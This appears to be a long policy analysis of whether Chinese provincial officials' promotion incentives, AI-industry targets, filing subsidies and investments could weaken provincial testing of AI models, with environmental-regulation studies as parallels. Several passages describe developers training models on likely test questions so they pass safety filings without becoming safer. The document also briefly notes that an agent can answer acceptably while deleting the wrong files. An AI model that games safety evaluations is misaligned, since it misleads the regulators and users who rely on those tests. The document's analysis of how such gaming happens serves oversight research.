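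The newest study, *Career Incentives, Land Allocation, and Local Government Debt* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), again finds that growth helps city leaders win promotion, but growth stops mattering once a newly appointed provincial superior shares the leader's birthplace. Leaders with such a tie move six to seven percentage points of the land supply from industrial to residential use, and they borrow less. City leaders presumably have little say in when a new superior arrives, so this is fairly good evidence that they change their policies when growth no longer affects their careers. The study is hard to reconcile with Wiebe's results, and its finding about connections is the reverse of what Jia and colleagues found for provinces, where growth counted most for leaders with connections.

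Most of these studies measure whether a leader won the next promotion. Zeng and Wong object in *Time Is Power* that a single promotion is a poor guide to a career, because officials have to rise fast enough to beat the age limits. They find that growth speeds up officials' promotion, but not enough to get them past those limits.

Growth therefore probably helps some leaders win promotion, but the claim that superiors generally promote leaders for growth is too strong. The AI filing is a provincial matter, so studies of provincial leaders are the most relevant, and they suggest that leaders with a patron in Beijing have the most to gain from growth.

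Even for such a leader, one chatbot's contribution to GDP would barely affect the chance of promotion. In a hypothetical province with a GDP of 5 trillion yuan, a chatbot that adds 500 million yuan raises growth by 0.01 percentage points. If the standard deviation of provincial growth is two percentage points, that is one two-hundredth of a standard deviation. If a whole standard deviation raises the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points, the chatbot raises it by less than 0.03 points. No sensible leader would risk a scandal for so small a gain. Promotion incentives could weaken the tests only if superiors gave AI far more weight than its share of GDP, or if leniency helped a great many models at once.

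The argument can't be dismissed yet, because leaders act on what they believe. The officials Shen interviewed were convinced that strong growth mattered for promotion, and a leader who thinks so may pressure testers even if statisticians later find no reward for growth. Du and Li (2023), in *When Growth Stumbles, Pollute?*, provide some evidence of such behaviour. They found that higher American tariffs during the trade war worsened air quality in China. One would expect lost exports to reduce production and make the air cleaner, so the result fits the idea that officials relaxed enforcement to protect growth.

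The other reason is money. Wiebe's *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* cites an argument by Su and co-authors that local governments pursued growth because a 1994 tax reform had moved much of their revenue to the central government. AI companies pay taxes, so a province could want them to succeed even if growth never helped anyone's career. Shih and colleagues' finding that revenue helped provincial leaders rise in the Party makes this explanation more plausible. The argument for lenient testing would then rest on revenue instead of growth.

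### When safety enters the evaluation

Superiors can reward other things too. The Party's promotion rules list integrity, competence, diligence, achievement and honesty. According to Shen, superiors judged competence and achievement mainly by economic development until about 2010.

Speeches about safety do not change much by themselves. The central government repeatedly stressed environmental protection after 2002, but Wu and colleagues show that the environment's share of urban infrastructure investment fell from 25.4% in 2000 to 19.1% in 2006. Top officials in cities that spent more on the environment were less likely to be promoted. The researchers warn that this is only a correlation, but an official who noticed it would have had little reason to spend more.

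A *one-vote veto* is a much stronger tool because missing a veto target cancels an official's good results elsewhere in the yearly evaluation. In the early 1990s, the Party made social stability a veto target, so a leader with excellent growth could still fail because of serious unrest. The 2006–2010 five-year plan treated certain kinds of pollution similarly, including sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain.

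The previous plan had the same national target for reducing sulphur dioxide, but missing it had no clear consequences for local leaders. Shen (2022) reports in *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control* that emissions rose by 28% under the earlier plan and fell by 14% under the later one. But other things changed along with the promotion rules. The number of site inspectors grew by nearly 20%, the government closed many small coal power plants, and it doubled the pollution fee between 2004 and 2007, which made cleaning up slightly cheaper on average than paying the fee.

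Wu, Feng and Ma (2024), in *Promotion Incentives and Environmental Regulation*, applied difference-in-differences to 286 cities to try to isolate the effect of the veto. They found that it significantly reduced industrial sulphur dioxide and slowed growth somewhat, but only the pollutants covered by the targets fell. Mayors who met their targets were more likely to be promoted. Meeting the targets had no statistically significant effect on promotion for the cities' Party secretaries, who outrank the mayors.

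Nearly every city received a target, which makes it difficult to compare cities with and without one. Only 15 of the 252 prefectures in Shen's data had no binding target, and their earlier trends were very different from the rest. Comparing cities with larger and smaller targets avoids part of this problem, but it is unclear how officials set the size of each target.

Wu and Cao (2021), in *Greening the career incentive structure for local officials in China*, used satellite data on air pollution from 2001 to 2014 and found that leaders of Chinese counties with cleaner air were more likely to be promoted. This link could have other causes, for example if ambitious officials tend to get jobs in cleaner counties, so the researchers used differences in pollution caused by weather, such as wind, that officials can't control. They found no evidence of this link for the Party secretaries of prefectures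 or provinces.

Jia and colleagues decided against using a method like Wu and Cao's to study growth, because superiors who reward lucky growth may only be mistaking luck for skill. By the same reasoning, Wu and Cao's result, which relies on the weather, may mean that superiors rewarded some county leaders for a favourable wind. A province whose developers happen to be careful could likewise get credit for strict AI testing that it never did.

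In both studies, safety results helped the careers of lower-ranking officials but had no clear effect on those of their superiors. This weakens the case that an AI safety target would make provincial Party secretaries stricter. The evidence is not conclusive, because there are far fewer provincial leaders than county leaders, which makes a real effect at the provincial level harder to detect. A provincial leader might also fear a veto even if he or she expects no reward for passing it.

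Binding targets can also lead to crackdowns. Shen describes how local governments under pressure to reduce air pollution have shut down entire industrial sectors, despite the risk of unrest among laid-off workers. A province could similarly hold back every doubtful AI model in the months before an evaluation. Fewer unsafe models would pass and more safe ones would be refused, but the testers would be no better at telling them apart.

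A leader's background can also matter. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2023) found in *Environmentally-Inclined Politicians and Local Environmental Performance* that listed companies emitted less sulphur dioxide in cities whose politicians had worked in environmental jobs. The effect was weaker in a politician's second term. A provincial leader who once worked in internet regulation might take AI tests more seriously, whatever the evaluation rules are.

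How much this applies to AI depends on what provincial leaders are evaluated on. A few points for AI safety among hundreds would change little, and a separate score for the size of the AI industry could easily outweigh them. A veto for AI safety would matter more. The existing veto for social stability may already cover a chatbot that helps set off protests, but it would probably not cover one that leaks private data or discriminates against job applicants.

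### How strictness changes over a leader's term

Promotion incentives may also make a province stricter in some years than in others. Officials and experts told Shen in interviews that superiors like to see growth rise steadily and pay most attention to a leader's later years. Growth in the first year reflects the predecessor's work, and a slow start makes later improvement look better. A leader therefore has reason to be relatively strict with industry early and to relax enforcement later.

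Official terms last five years, but leaders seldom serve exactly that long. Among 781 prefecture Party secretaries who served between 2000 and 2010, time in office ranged from one year to 11, with a median of four. Just over half were promoted at the end, and only about 3% were demoted. Terms also start in different years in different places, so in any given year some leaders are new and others are about to leave. This helps researchers compare the two groups, because a national trend cannot easily explain a difference between them.

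To test the idea on sulphur dioxide, Shen needed a measure of strictness that did not depend on local statistics. Factories can remove the gas with scrubbers, but these are expensive to run, and many factories used them consistently only when they expected an inspector. Burning coal also releases nitrogen dioxide, which regulators were not targeting at the time. If satellites detect a lot of nitrogen dioxide and little sulphur dioxide, the scrubbers are probably running and enforcement is probably strict.

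In prefectures with high reduction targets, enforcement of pollution rules gradually loosened during a leader's time in office under the 2001–2005 plan. It became more consistent in 2006–2010, when missing the target could damage a leader's career. Satellite data and official statistics agreed on this pattern, but the satellite data begin only in 2005, so most of the evidence for the earlier loosening comes from official figures, which many people distrust. *Environmental Political Business Cycles* also describes a cycle in enforcement and attributes it to officials' career incentives.

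If AI testing followed the earlier pattern, a chatbot submitted in a leader's fourth year would get an easier test than the same chatbot submitted in the first year. Outsiders would struggle to detect this. China has only 31 provinces, including the province-level cities, and the filing has existed for about three years, so there have been few changes of leader. An increase in approvals late in a term might also mean only that more companies had applied.

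### Whose career a tester follows

A leader who wants lenient tests still needs the testers to cooperate, and under dual leadership they answer to the central CAC as well as to the province. Local environmental bureaus are the closest parallel that researchers have studied, since they worked under the same arrangement for many years.

Shen found that a prefecture's bureau tended to side with the prefecture's government, which was one of the bureau's main sources of funds. The provincial bureau could supervise the prefecture's bureau but had no power over the prefecture's government. Local leaders could relax enforcement with a phone call, for example by asking the bureau to inspect less at large factories with many male workers, who might protest if they lost their jobs. People who lived near a polluted river would demand that the bureau's chief swim in it, but a member of one bureau's staff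 told Shen that the party secretary should be the one to swim.

A provincial CAC is in a similar position, but a leader who wanted to influence its tests would face some obstacles that prefecture leaders did not. In pollution control, the government that gained most from a factory usually also controlled the inspectors. With an AI model, much of the benefit goes to the developer's city, while the testers work for the province. The mayor of Guangzhou may badly want a local chatbot to pass, but does not appoint the staff of the Guangdong CAC. The province's Party secretary has more power over the staff, but also has many more important concerns than one chatbot.

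Beijing and Shanghai, home to many of China's leading AI developers, are province-level cities, so the same leaders oversee the local economy and the local CAC. If promotion incentives do weaken testing, these cities are a good place to look for evidence of it, although their CAC offices may also have the most experienced testers.

The central CAC may also have more influence over its provincial offices than the environment ministry had over local bureaus. Provincial leaders probably find its complaints harder to ignore because it is also a Party body. Provincial leaders and the central CAC want much the same thing on political questions, since a chatbot that insults the national leadership would embarrass both. A tester who is strict on these questions therefore pleases both. Their interests are more likely to differ on privacy, discrimination or bad medical advice, where a provincial leader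 may see a delay to a promising company as the bigger problem.

Testers may have different incentives from the head of their office. The head can hope for another senior post in the province, while a junior tester mainly has to satisfy the head.

Official CVs could help show whom the heads of provincial CACs have reason to please. Jia and colleagues used such records to trace the connections of provincial leaders, and researchers could use them to see where former provincial CAC heads went next. If most moved to other jobs in the same province, their careers probably depended on local leaders. Frequent moves to the central CAC, or to CAC offices in other provinces, would suggest that impressing Beijing helped their careers.

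## Growth targets and local rewards for approved models

Provincial leaders have targets to meet even if they no longer hope for promotion. Governments at every level publish an annual GDP growth target. Many also set *industry targets*, such as for the revenue of local AI companies or the share of people who use AI agents. These targets could make testing more lenient if approved models help to meet them.

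### How growth targets rise from level to level

China's growth targets are now guidelines rather than the orders they were in the planned economy, but officials spend months preparing them. Lower levels of government usually set higher targets than the level above. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019) call this "top-down amplification" in *Target Setting in Tournaments*. In a 2017 draft of the paper, they report that provinces' five-year targets for 1996 to 2010 were on average at least two percentage points above the national ones. Between 2004 and 2015, cities typically added two to three points to their province's annual target. A national target of 7% could therefore become 9% for a province and 11% or 12% for one of its cities.

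Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a contest model. Leaders at the same level compete for one promotion, and each leader's chance of winning is their score divided by the sum of all the scores. In a simple version, the score is a constant plus actual growth minus the target.

Suppose the constant is 5 and two cities grow by 8% and 6%. If the province's target is 4%, the scores are 9 and 7, and the leader of the faster city has a 56% chance of promotion. If the target is 8%, the scores are 5 and 3, and the chance rises to 63%. The same two-point lead in growth improves a leader's chance of promotion more under the higher target, so both leaders have more reason to pursue growth.

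A superior cannot keep raising the target, because leaders will eventually decide the effort isn't worth it and give up. Leaders with few rivals have a better chance of winning, so they will tolerate a higher target before giving up. China has 31 provinces, but the average province has only ten or eleven prefecture-level cities. According to the model, a province can therefore push its cities harder than Beijing can push the provinces. The model also predicts that provinces with fewer cities will set higher targets, and the data support this.

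This explanation assumes that growth helps leaders win promotion, which Wiebe's replications call into question for city leaders. Whether or not it is right, provinces have tended to set growth targets above the national one, though this pattern has weakened. Every province did so in 2012, compared with 84% in 2016, after Xi Jinping said that growth should count for less. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government Information Office's *What can we learn from China's provincial-level GDP targets?* (2026), 15 provinces aimed for more than 5% in 2025 and only six did in 2026. Xinhua's *China sets 2026 economic growth target at 4.5-5 pct* (2026) gives the national target as 4.5% to 5%, so most provinces no longer aim above the top of the national range.

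Provinces also often miss their targets. In 2025, 16 of the 31 did, and the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang has met its target only once in the last eleven attempts.

Local governments also have much more powerful ways to raise growth than approving chatbots. *Taming Cycles* (Chang, Wang and Xiong, 2025) examines how they responded after 2010 when growth fell below target. According to *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, for each percentage point of shortfall, provinces increased infrastructure investment by about 0.4% of GDP and city governments' debt rose by 0.76% of GDP. In an economy the size of Beijing's, about 5.2 trillion yuan, the extra infrastructure investment would be roughly 21 billion yuan.

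Officials can also adjust the growth figures they report. *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* finds that provinces reported growth at or just above their targets about four times as often as growth just below them, and prefectures about five times as often. A last-minute increase in actual investment could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

The GDP target therefore gives a province little reason to approve an unsafe model. Targets for the AI industry matter more, because a few large developers can visibly affect a province's progress toward them.

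### Industry targets for AI

China's cabinet, the State Council, sets the national AI targets. It wants adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Huanqiu's report on the council's "AI+" opinions (2025).

Local governments sometimes raise national AI targets, as they do with GDP targets, but not always. Chongqing, a province-level city in the south-west, raised the national target of 70% by 2027. Its *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) aims to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% by 2027. Fujian province copied the national figures, according to GMT8press' *Fujian* (2025).

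Other provinces set targets in yuan. Jiangsu wants an AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2027, according to Huanqiu's *江苏提出目标:2027年人工智能产业规模迈过万亿元大关* (2026). Wang (2026) reports in China City News that Beijing wants its core AI industry to pass the same mark within two years. Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026) cites an estimate of just over 450 billion yuan for the city's whole AI industry in 2025. Even if the two figures cover the same companies, Beijing would need growth of almost 50% a year, while its core industry grew by about 25% in the first half of 2025.

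Some plans also set a target number of models. Beijing's plan for 2024 and 2025 aimed for three to five advanced base models and 100 excellent models for particular industries. The Hunan Provincial Government aims for about 50 industry models by 2027, according to *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025). Models for a company's own use don't need a filing, but a late filing for a public chatbot can delay progress towards the target.

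The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) lists 13 indicators for 2030, two of which are safety targets. The 11 that measure growth and activity, such as the number of AI companies, are "expected", a label that Chinese planners use for goals they hope to reach. The two safety targets are "binding" and require that at most 5% of training data contain illegal information and at least 90% of model outputs be acceptable.

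This ranking contradicts the idea that local governments always put growth first, but the safety targets are less demanding than they look. The 90% target equals the pass mark in the national standard, so a model that just passes its filing test already meets it. Chongqing gives no figure for 2025, so progress is hard to judge. As with the filing test, whoever writes the questions can raise the score by making them easier.

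### Approved models as a political result

Local leaders already include model filings among the achievements they announce. On 25 January 2026, Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, told the city's legislature that Beijing still led the country in registered and launched large language models. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Report on the Work of the Government 2026 (Part I)* (2026) puts this claim in the same part of the speech as electric car production, new drug approvals and the number of high-technology companies. Shanghai's science and technology commission lists 137 filed models among the city's results.

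The mayor's claim suggests that officials who increase the number of filings can expect some credit, but it was part of a review of 2025, so it does not show that Beijing has a target for them. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Culture and Tourism's *北京市文化和旅游局承担2026年市政府工作报告重点任务和重要民生实事项目* (2026) shows how the city follows up on its work report by dividing it into numbered tasks, assigning each part to named bureaus and recording their progress for the quarter. One task is to improve 20 hotels and other lodging businesses in the city centre. If the city set its CAC office a similar target for filings, the testers would have a direct reason to approve more models.

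A lead in filings is also easy to exaggerate. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counts 201 filed models in early January, which it describes as 30% of the national total. MLex's total of 748 for the end of 2025 would make Beijing's share about 27%. More importantly, companies had made 109 of the 201 by fine-tuning, or further training, models that already had a filing, and had developed only 92 independently. A city could climb the ranking without weakening any test by encouraging companies to file many small variations of the same model.

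### What local governments pay for

In December 2025, Chongqing's economy and information technology commission and four other city agencies introduced a 500,000 yuan reward for a company that obtains its first filing from the central CAC. The commission's *重庆市进一步推进软件和信息服务业“满天星”行动计划若干政策* (2025) includes the reward and runs to the end of 2027.

Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou, pays up to 1 million yuan for a first national filing. A filing also makes a company eligible for other funding, according to the text of the district's rules on the trade site Laoyaoba. The district can cover up to half of the company's spending on optimising its model, up to 1.5 million yuan a year, and up to 60% of a new subsidiary's rent. The city and the district share the cost equally.

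Two other cities have proposed similar support. A draft policy from the Hangzhou municipal government (2025) would give a company up to 500,000 yuan, depending on how much it spent on evaluating its model and similar costs. It would also provide up to 50 million yuan towards training leading base models that have the required filing. For companies with a filing, Zhuhai's draft *珠海市推动人工智能与机器人产业高质量发展若干措施* (2025) would raise the city's subsidy for computing power from 50% to 60% of the cost.

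Beijing's *model vouchers* go to customers instead of developers. Under the city's *模型券奖励政策申报说明* (2024), a Beijing company, school or hospital can recover up to half of what it pays to use another company's model through an API, capped at 5 million yuan a year. The model must have a filing from the central CAC.

| Place | Support | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Chongqing | 500,000 yuan for a first filing | Developer |
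| Haizhu district | Up to 1 million yuan for a first filing, plus access to other subsidies | Developer |
| Hangzhou (draft) | Up to 500,000 yuan, based on evaluation costs | Developer |
| Zhuhai (draft) | 60% of computing costs instead of 50% | Developer |
| Beijing | Up to half the cost of using a filed model | Customer |

These sums are small for a large developer, and some are small compared with other rewards in the same policies. Chongqing pays a software company 20 million yuan when it first employs more than 10,000 software workers, which is 40 times the 500,000 yuan reward for a filing. The local newspaper site Yongchuanwang (2026) reports that attracting workers is the plan's core task. The filing reward probably matters most to small companies, which might be able to pay for a proper safety evaluation with it. If so, it could improve the models that reach the testers.

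### Whether rewards make tests more lenient

The local government pays the rewards to companies and their customers, so a tester in the provincial CAC gains nothing directly from an approval. The rewards are better evidence of what local leaders want than of what testers will do.

They also depend on the central CAC's decision, so a province gains much less from lenient testing when the central review is strict. In the earlier example, a strict province forwards 12 unsafe models and a lax one forwards 32. If the central review catches 80% of unsafe models, the lax province gets, on average, four more approvals and 16 more rejections than the strict one. If the central review catches none, the lax province gets 20 more approvals and no rejections.

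When the central review is strict, a province that wants more filings has better options than leniency. It can help companies fix unsafe models before they apply, or it can stop holding back safe ones. In the same example, holding back no safe models would raise safe approvals from 48.6 to 54. That gain of 5.4 is larger than the four additional approvals from leniency, and the province would send Beijing no additional unsafe models.

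Beijing's vouchers give the city even less reason to be lenient with its own developers, because the vouchers also increase demand for filed models from other cities. A hospital in Beijing can use a voucher for a model from Shanghai or Hangzhou, as long as the model has a filing and the hospital has no ownership ties to the developer.

Unlike filings, registrations are completed by the local CAC without a central review. Beijing Daily reports the city's 147 registrations alongside its filings and combines them in one total. A local office that wanted to raise this total could register doubtful applications without risking rejection by the central CAC. If rewards or rankings weaken tests, the effect will probably appear in registrations first.

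### When the tester also helps the applicant

Some provincial CACs directly promote the industry they test. In October 2023, Shanghai's Party cyberspace office (the city's CAC under its Party name) and four other agencies issued a plan to support large models. The plan, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023), promises rewards for major results and a national-level centre for testing models, and commits the city to guiding companies through safety assessments and filings.

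Helping companies comply is a normal part of a regulator's work, and a company that understands the rules is less likely to launch a service illegally. But the plan is awkward for an office that also tests models. Having promised to help build a world-class AI industry, the office may find it harder to explain to other agencies why it is holding back the city's best-known model. Chongqing's 2025 plan instead makes the Party cyberspace office responsible for safety tasks and has other agencies recruit and support AI companies.

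Beijing goes furthest in helping applicants. GMT8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports on a press conference the city held in February 2026, with Beijing's CAC among the participants. Officials said new "one-on-one" guidance had cut the average filing time from four months to two and had helped 54 models obtain a filing and 43 products complete a registration. They said the city now had 216 filed models.

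The most favourable explanation is that companies now submit better applications. A developer that leaves out its keyword list or describes its training data badly may lose weeks correcting the documents, but an experienced official can spot such mistakes in an afternoon. Catching them early would shorten the filing without making the test less strict.

Officials may also be coaching companies to pass the test. They know which questions have caused trouble for other models, and a company that learns this can train its model on those questions without fixing similar weaknesses. The model would pass sooner without being much safer. The risk is greater if the same people guide a company and then test its model, since failing the model would mean rejecting work they had helped with.

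Lighter testing by Beijing's CAC is a poor explanation for such a large drop in the average time, unless the central review also became lighter or the figure covers only the city's part of the process. Asking fewer questions or accepting more borderline answers would shorten the city's stage but not the central one. If Beijing's CAC forwarded more unsafe models as a result, a strict central review would return more of them and companies would have to start again, which could raise the average time.

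The mix of applications may have changed too. Companies that fine-tune a filed model probably have less to explain than those that build their own. If a fine-tuned model took one month and an original one took five, raising the share of fine-tuned models from 25% to 75% would cut the average from four months to two. Such a large shift in a short time seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the drop.

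The average may be misleading because it presumably covers only completed filings, so a company that has been waiting for a year does not affect it until its model passes.

Filing times in Beijing probably fell mainly because applications improved, since incomplete paperwork is common in any new procedure and easy to correct. But the published figures cannot rule out coaching. Researchers could check for it by testing models that Beijing filed before and after the guidance began with new questions. If the later models did well on familiar kinds of question and badly on unfamiliar ones, coaching would be the likely cause. Researchers could also compare filing times in other provinces over the same period. If those fell just as much, the central CAC was probably responsible, as its head had promised in 2024 to improve the process.

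When a voice assistant for Mercedes-Benz cars obtained a filing in November 2025, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) described the model as "recommended for filing by Beijing". Recommending a model puts the city partly on the company's side, even though a tester is supposed to look for reasons to reject it.

### When local officials vouched for companies before

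China's subsidies for electric vehicles relied on a similar arrangement. Manufacturers applied through local government departments, which checked the claims and passed them up to the central ministries that paid. In September 2016, after inspecting 90 companies, the finance ministry named five that had fraudulently claimed about 1 billion yuan in total. One, Gemsea in Suzhou, had faked the production and sale of vehicles. Others had claimed subsidies for vehicles they had not finished.

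Local officials may have known about the fraud, or they may have checked the papers carelessly. Either way, they had little reason to look closely, because the central government was paying and the factories provided local jobs. AI filings have a similar imbalance, because the developer's home city gets the jobs and taxes, while an unsafe chatbot can harm users anywhere in China.

Checking is much easier for the central CAC than it was for the finance ministry, however. Inspectors had to visit factories and count vehicles to discover the fraud, but a reviewer in Beijing can question a chatbot from a desk. If the central CAC relies on a province's report anyway, it does so to save time.

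High-technology companies that qualify for a tax cut pay 15% corporate income tax instead of the usual 25%. Among other conditions, they must spend a minimum share of their sales on research, which is 3% for the largest companies. Provincial bodies certify the companies and report them to a national office. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to study how companies responded to the tax cut.

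An unusually large number of companies reported research spending just above the minimum. Some had actually increased their spending, but others had relabelled administrative costs as research. The researchers estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending. They did not show that provincial officials helped, and the officials may have been unable to tell relabelled costs from real research spending.

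The closest equivalent in AI testing is a model that improves just enough to pass. A developer could raise its score above 90% by preparing it for the likely questions, without any bribe or false document. The tax study gives some reason for optimism, because real research increased along with the relabelling. A pass mark can make models safer even if some developers exploit it.

Local governments also benefit when more companies qualify as national high-technology companies. Beijing's mayor said in the same January speech that the city now had more than 30,000 of them. A province that wants more has little reason to question a company's accounts, and it could treat AI developers' safety reports the same way.

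### Local governments as investors

A local government that owns part of an AI developer has a more direct interest in its success than one that only collects taxes from it. In March 2025, the Beijing developer Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included a company owned by the city of Hangzhou, and another 500 million yuan from Huafa, a company owned by the city of Zhuhai. Such a stake could lose value if the filing for an important new model failed.

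These investors do not control the test, however. Zhipu is based in Beijing, so it applies through Beijing's CAC, and neither Hangzhou nor Zhuhai appoints that office's staff. The conflict of interest is greater when the investor and the tester belong to the same province-level government. Beijing and Shanghai use public funds to support AI companies, and Chongqing's 2025 plan encourages state investment funds to back the development of models and agents.

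Chongqing gives its state-owned companies another reason to invest in AI. When the city evaluates their business results, it counts AI spending that they record as research as if it were profit. A manager can therefore invest in AI without hurting the company's evaluation. The rule also rewards managers who label ordinary software purchases as AI research, and the tax study suggests that some will do so.

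The State Council's 2025 opinions call for better rules on evaluating state investments in AI and supervising their risks, and for improvements to safety assessment and filing. A rule that kept officials who manage a city's investments away from its AI tests would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but the province's leaders would still oversee both the investments and the tests.

### Central warnings and subsidies for AI agents

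Beijing has also warned against too much local enthusiasm. At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. The following month, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, said the government would prevent disorderly competition in AI.

Local governments kept setting high targets after Xi's warning. Chongqing published its 80% adoption target in December 2025, and Jiangsu set a goal of a trillion-yuan AI industry in January 2026. Local officials could reasonably think Beijing wanted this, because the State Council had set national AI targets only weeks after Xi's remarks. His warning included no numbers, so it was easy to ignore when Beijing was also publishing targets.

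The newest subsidies are for AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as sending emails or changing files with little supervision. Chongqing covers 20% of the computing costs of software companies that develop agents, up to 1 million yuan a year. In April 2026, Guangzhou's Baiyun district introduced computing vouchers that also cover agent development, according to the district government's *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry* (2026). The law firm Merits & Tree reports in its *人工智能月刊* (2026) that Wuhan published draft support measures for agents in July.

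In the same month, the central CAC announced that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. The two announcements show how local governments can pay for new products while the central CAC deals with harmful ones afterwards. The campaign covered AI applications in general, so it does not show that Wuhan was subsidising something the centre considered dangerous.

Filing tests may be a poor safeguard for agents. The main test in the national standard grades a model's answers, but an agent can give acceptable answers while deleting the wrong files. Chongqing's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a platform for testing agents and proposes safety limits for highly autonomous ones. It also supports services that help one-person companies set up open-source agents, though these companies are unlikely to have anyone whose job is to check what the agents do.

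## Strict testing only where the centre measures

A province that wants more approved models can test chatbots rigorously on the subjects Beijing monitors and barely test them on the rest. This is *selective strictness*. Under *general leniency*, the province would test too little on every subject, including the ones Beijing monitors.

Selective strictness is harder to detect than general leniency. If a generally lenient province passed models that insulted national leaders, the central review or an angry public would soon expose it. A province that was strict only where the centre measures could keep a clean record for years while passing models that leaked private data.

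### How a reward for one task affects the others

The economic theory behind this comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers a bonus for their pupils' test scores. A school can easily measure basic skills, but not curiosity or good writing. The bonus may make teachers work harder, but critics fear it would also take time away from what the test leaves out.

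In a simple version of the model, a worker has two tasks and cares only about pay and total hours worked, so the worker spends each hour on whichever task pays better. If the employer can measure only one task and pays a bonus for it, the worker drops the other. Without the bonus, a worker willing to work a normal day for a fixed salary has no reason to neglect either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed salary can be the better contract even when one result is easy to measure.

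Suppose a provincial office spends 20 hours testing each chatbot, 10 on political questions and 10 on privacy, fraud and dangerous advice. Beijing then starts holding the office responsible for political slips. The office might raise its total to 24 hours but spend 22 of them on politics, which would cut its testing of the other risks from 10 hours to two. A generally lenient office might instead spend five hours on politics and five on the other risks.

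Real testers are unlikely to behave exactly this way. Many presumably care whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, even if nobody rewards them for catching it. Software can also ask a model another thousand questions with very little extra work, so the subjects hardly compete for testers' time at that stage. But they do compete for expert judgement, since few offices will have someone who can tell whether an answer about a virus is dangerous.

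### Factories on either side of a river monitor

A monitoring station on a river records pollution from upstream but not from a factory just downstream. This mattered little in the 1990s, when the stations were mainly used for science. But in 2003 the environment ministry set water quality targets for centrally controlled stations, and the readings began to count in local leaders' promotions.

He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, used this change to measure selective strictness. They compared factories just upstream of a station with factories just downstream, using a regression discontinuity design. Their data cover the areas around 161 stations between 2000 and 2007, with production data on 17,726 firms and emissions data on 9,797.

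In polluting industries, firms just upstream were more than 24% less productive than firms just downstream, meaning they got less output from the same labour and equipment. They also released 52% to 57% less pollution, depending on the estimation method, as measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard indicator of organic waste in water. Upstream firms had, on average, one more wastewater treatment system and operated for about 200 fewer hours a year.

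Productivity fell mainly because treatment equipment costs money without producing anything to sell. The loss equalled about two years of productivity growth for Chinese manufacturers at the time. Officials who also wanted economic growth therefore had good reason to demand the equipment from as few firms as possible. The effect reached only about five kilometres upstream of the station. Pollution from farther away disperses before it reaches the station, so cleaning it up would barely have improved the reading.

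Other explanations fit the evidence poorly. The gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002 and appeared in 2003, whereas it should have existed from the start if the ministry had built its stations below unproductive factories. He and colleagues found no sign that polluters moved downstream in these years to escape the rules. When they followed the same firms over time, they found that upstream polluters lost 19% of their productivity after 2003 relative to those downstream. They found no gap in clean industries, or around imaginary stations placed five kilometres from the real ones.

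Local officials' behaviour also supports this. Upstream firms paid more in pollution fees than downstream firms although they polluted less, so officials charged neighbouring factories at different rates. By an unwritten rule, the Party does not promote prefecture leaders who have reached 57. The gap was large under city Party secretaries young enough to hope for promotion, and small and statistically insignificant under older ones.

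Wu, Feng and Ma found no clear career benefit for city Party secretaries who met their pollution targets, so the secretaries may have overestimated how much a good reading would help them.

He and colleagues could match only 10% of firms between their two datasets, so they could not show that the same factories cut pollution and lost productivity. They found no significant effect on state-owned firms, but their sample included few of them.

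The evidence does not show that officials let downstream factories get worse. In one check, He and colleagues replaced the downstream firms with similar firms nowhere near a station, and they found no significant sign that pressure on upstream polluters had affected those downstream. Officials seem to have treated downstream factories as usual while paying extra attention to upstream ones. Average readings at the stations improved by more than half a grade on a six-point scale between 2002 and 2007. If AI testing works the same way, Beijing's attention to political content makes that part of the test stricter without necessarily making the rest worse.

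### Pollutants without a target

Officials can also be selective about what they measure at a single place. The five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 set a binding target for only one water pollutant, COD. All eleven provinces along the Yangtze met their COD targets, but the share of the river's water that failed the drinking standard rose from 20% in the early 2000s to over 30% in 2010.

To find out why, Chen, Kahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, estimated how seriously each city took pollution. They used the share of words in the city government's annual work report that came from sentences about the environment, which averaged 1.6% in 2005 and 2.8% in 2007. They then compared changes in this share with changes in water quality at about 100 stations in 57 cities.

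COD fell significantly in cities that gave the environment more space, but mercury, lead, phenol and the other pollutants without a target did not fall significantly, and petroleum increased. Several of these untargeted pollutants are more harmful to people than COD. Citing Holmstrom and Milgrom, Chen and colleagues argue that regulators need to design incentives carefully when local governments have several tasks.

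Polluting industries also moved, with paper and chemical production shrinking in the stricter cities and growing farther upstream, where the waste flowed past more people. An AI developer could likewise set up in a province with weaker tests and offer its chatbot to users all over China. However, Chen and colleagues studied factories, which faced much larger costs than AI developers do.

The study is less convincing than the one on river monitors. A work report shows what officials wanted to emphasise, which may differ from what they did. Average petroleum concentrations across all the stations fell from 0.048 to 0.030 milligrams per litre between 2005 and 2009, so the increase in stricter cities was probably only relative to other cities. It is also odd that COD improved without a matching improvement in biochemical oxygen demand, a closely related measure of organic waste. The data may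 be too noisy to show one, or some of the improvement in COD may not have been real.

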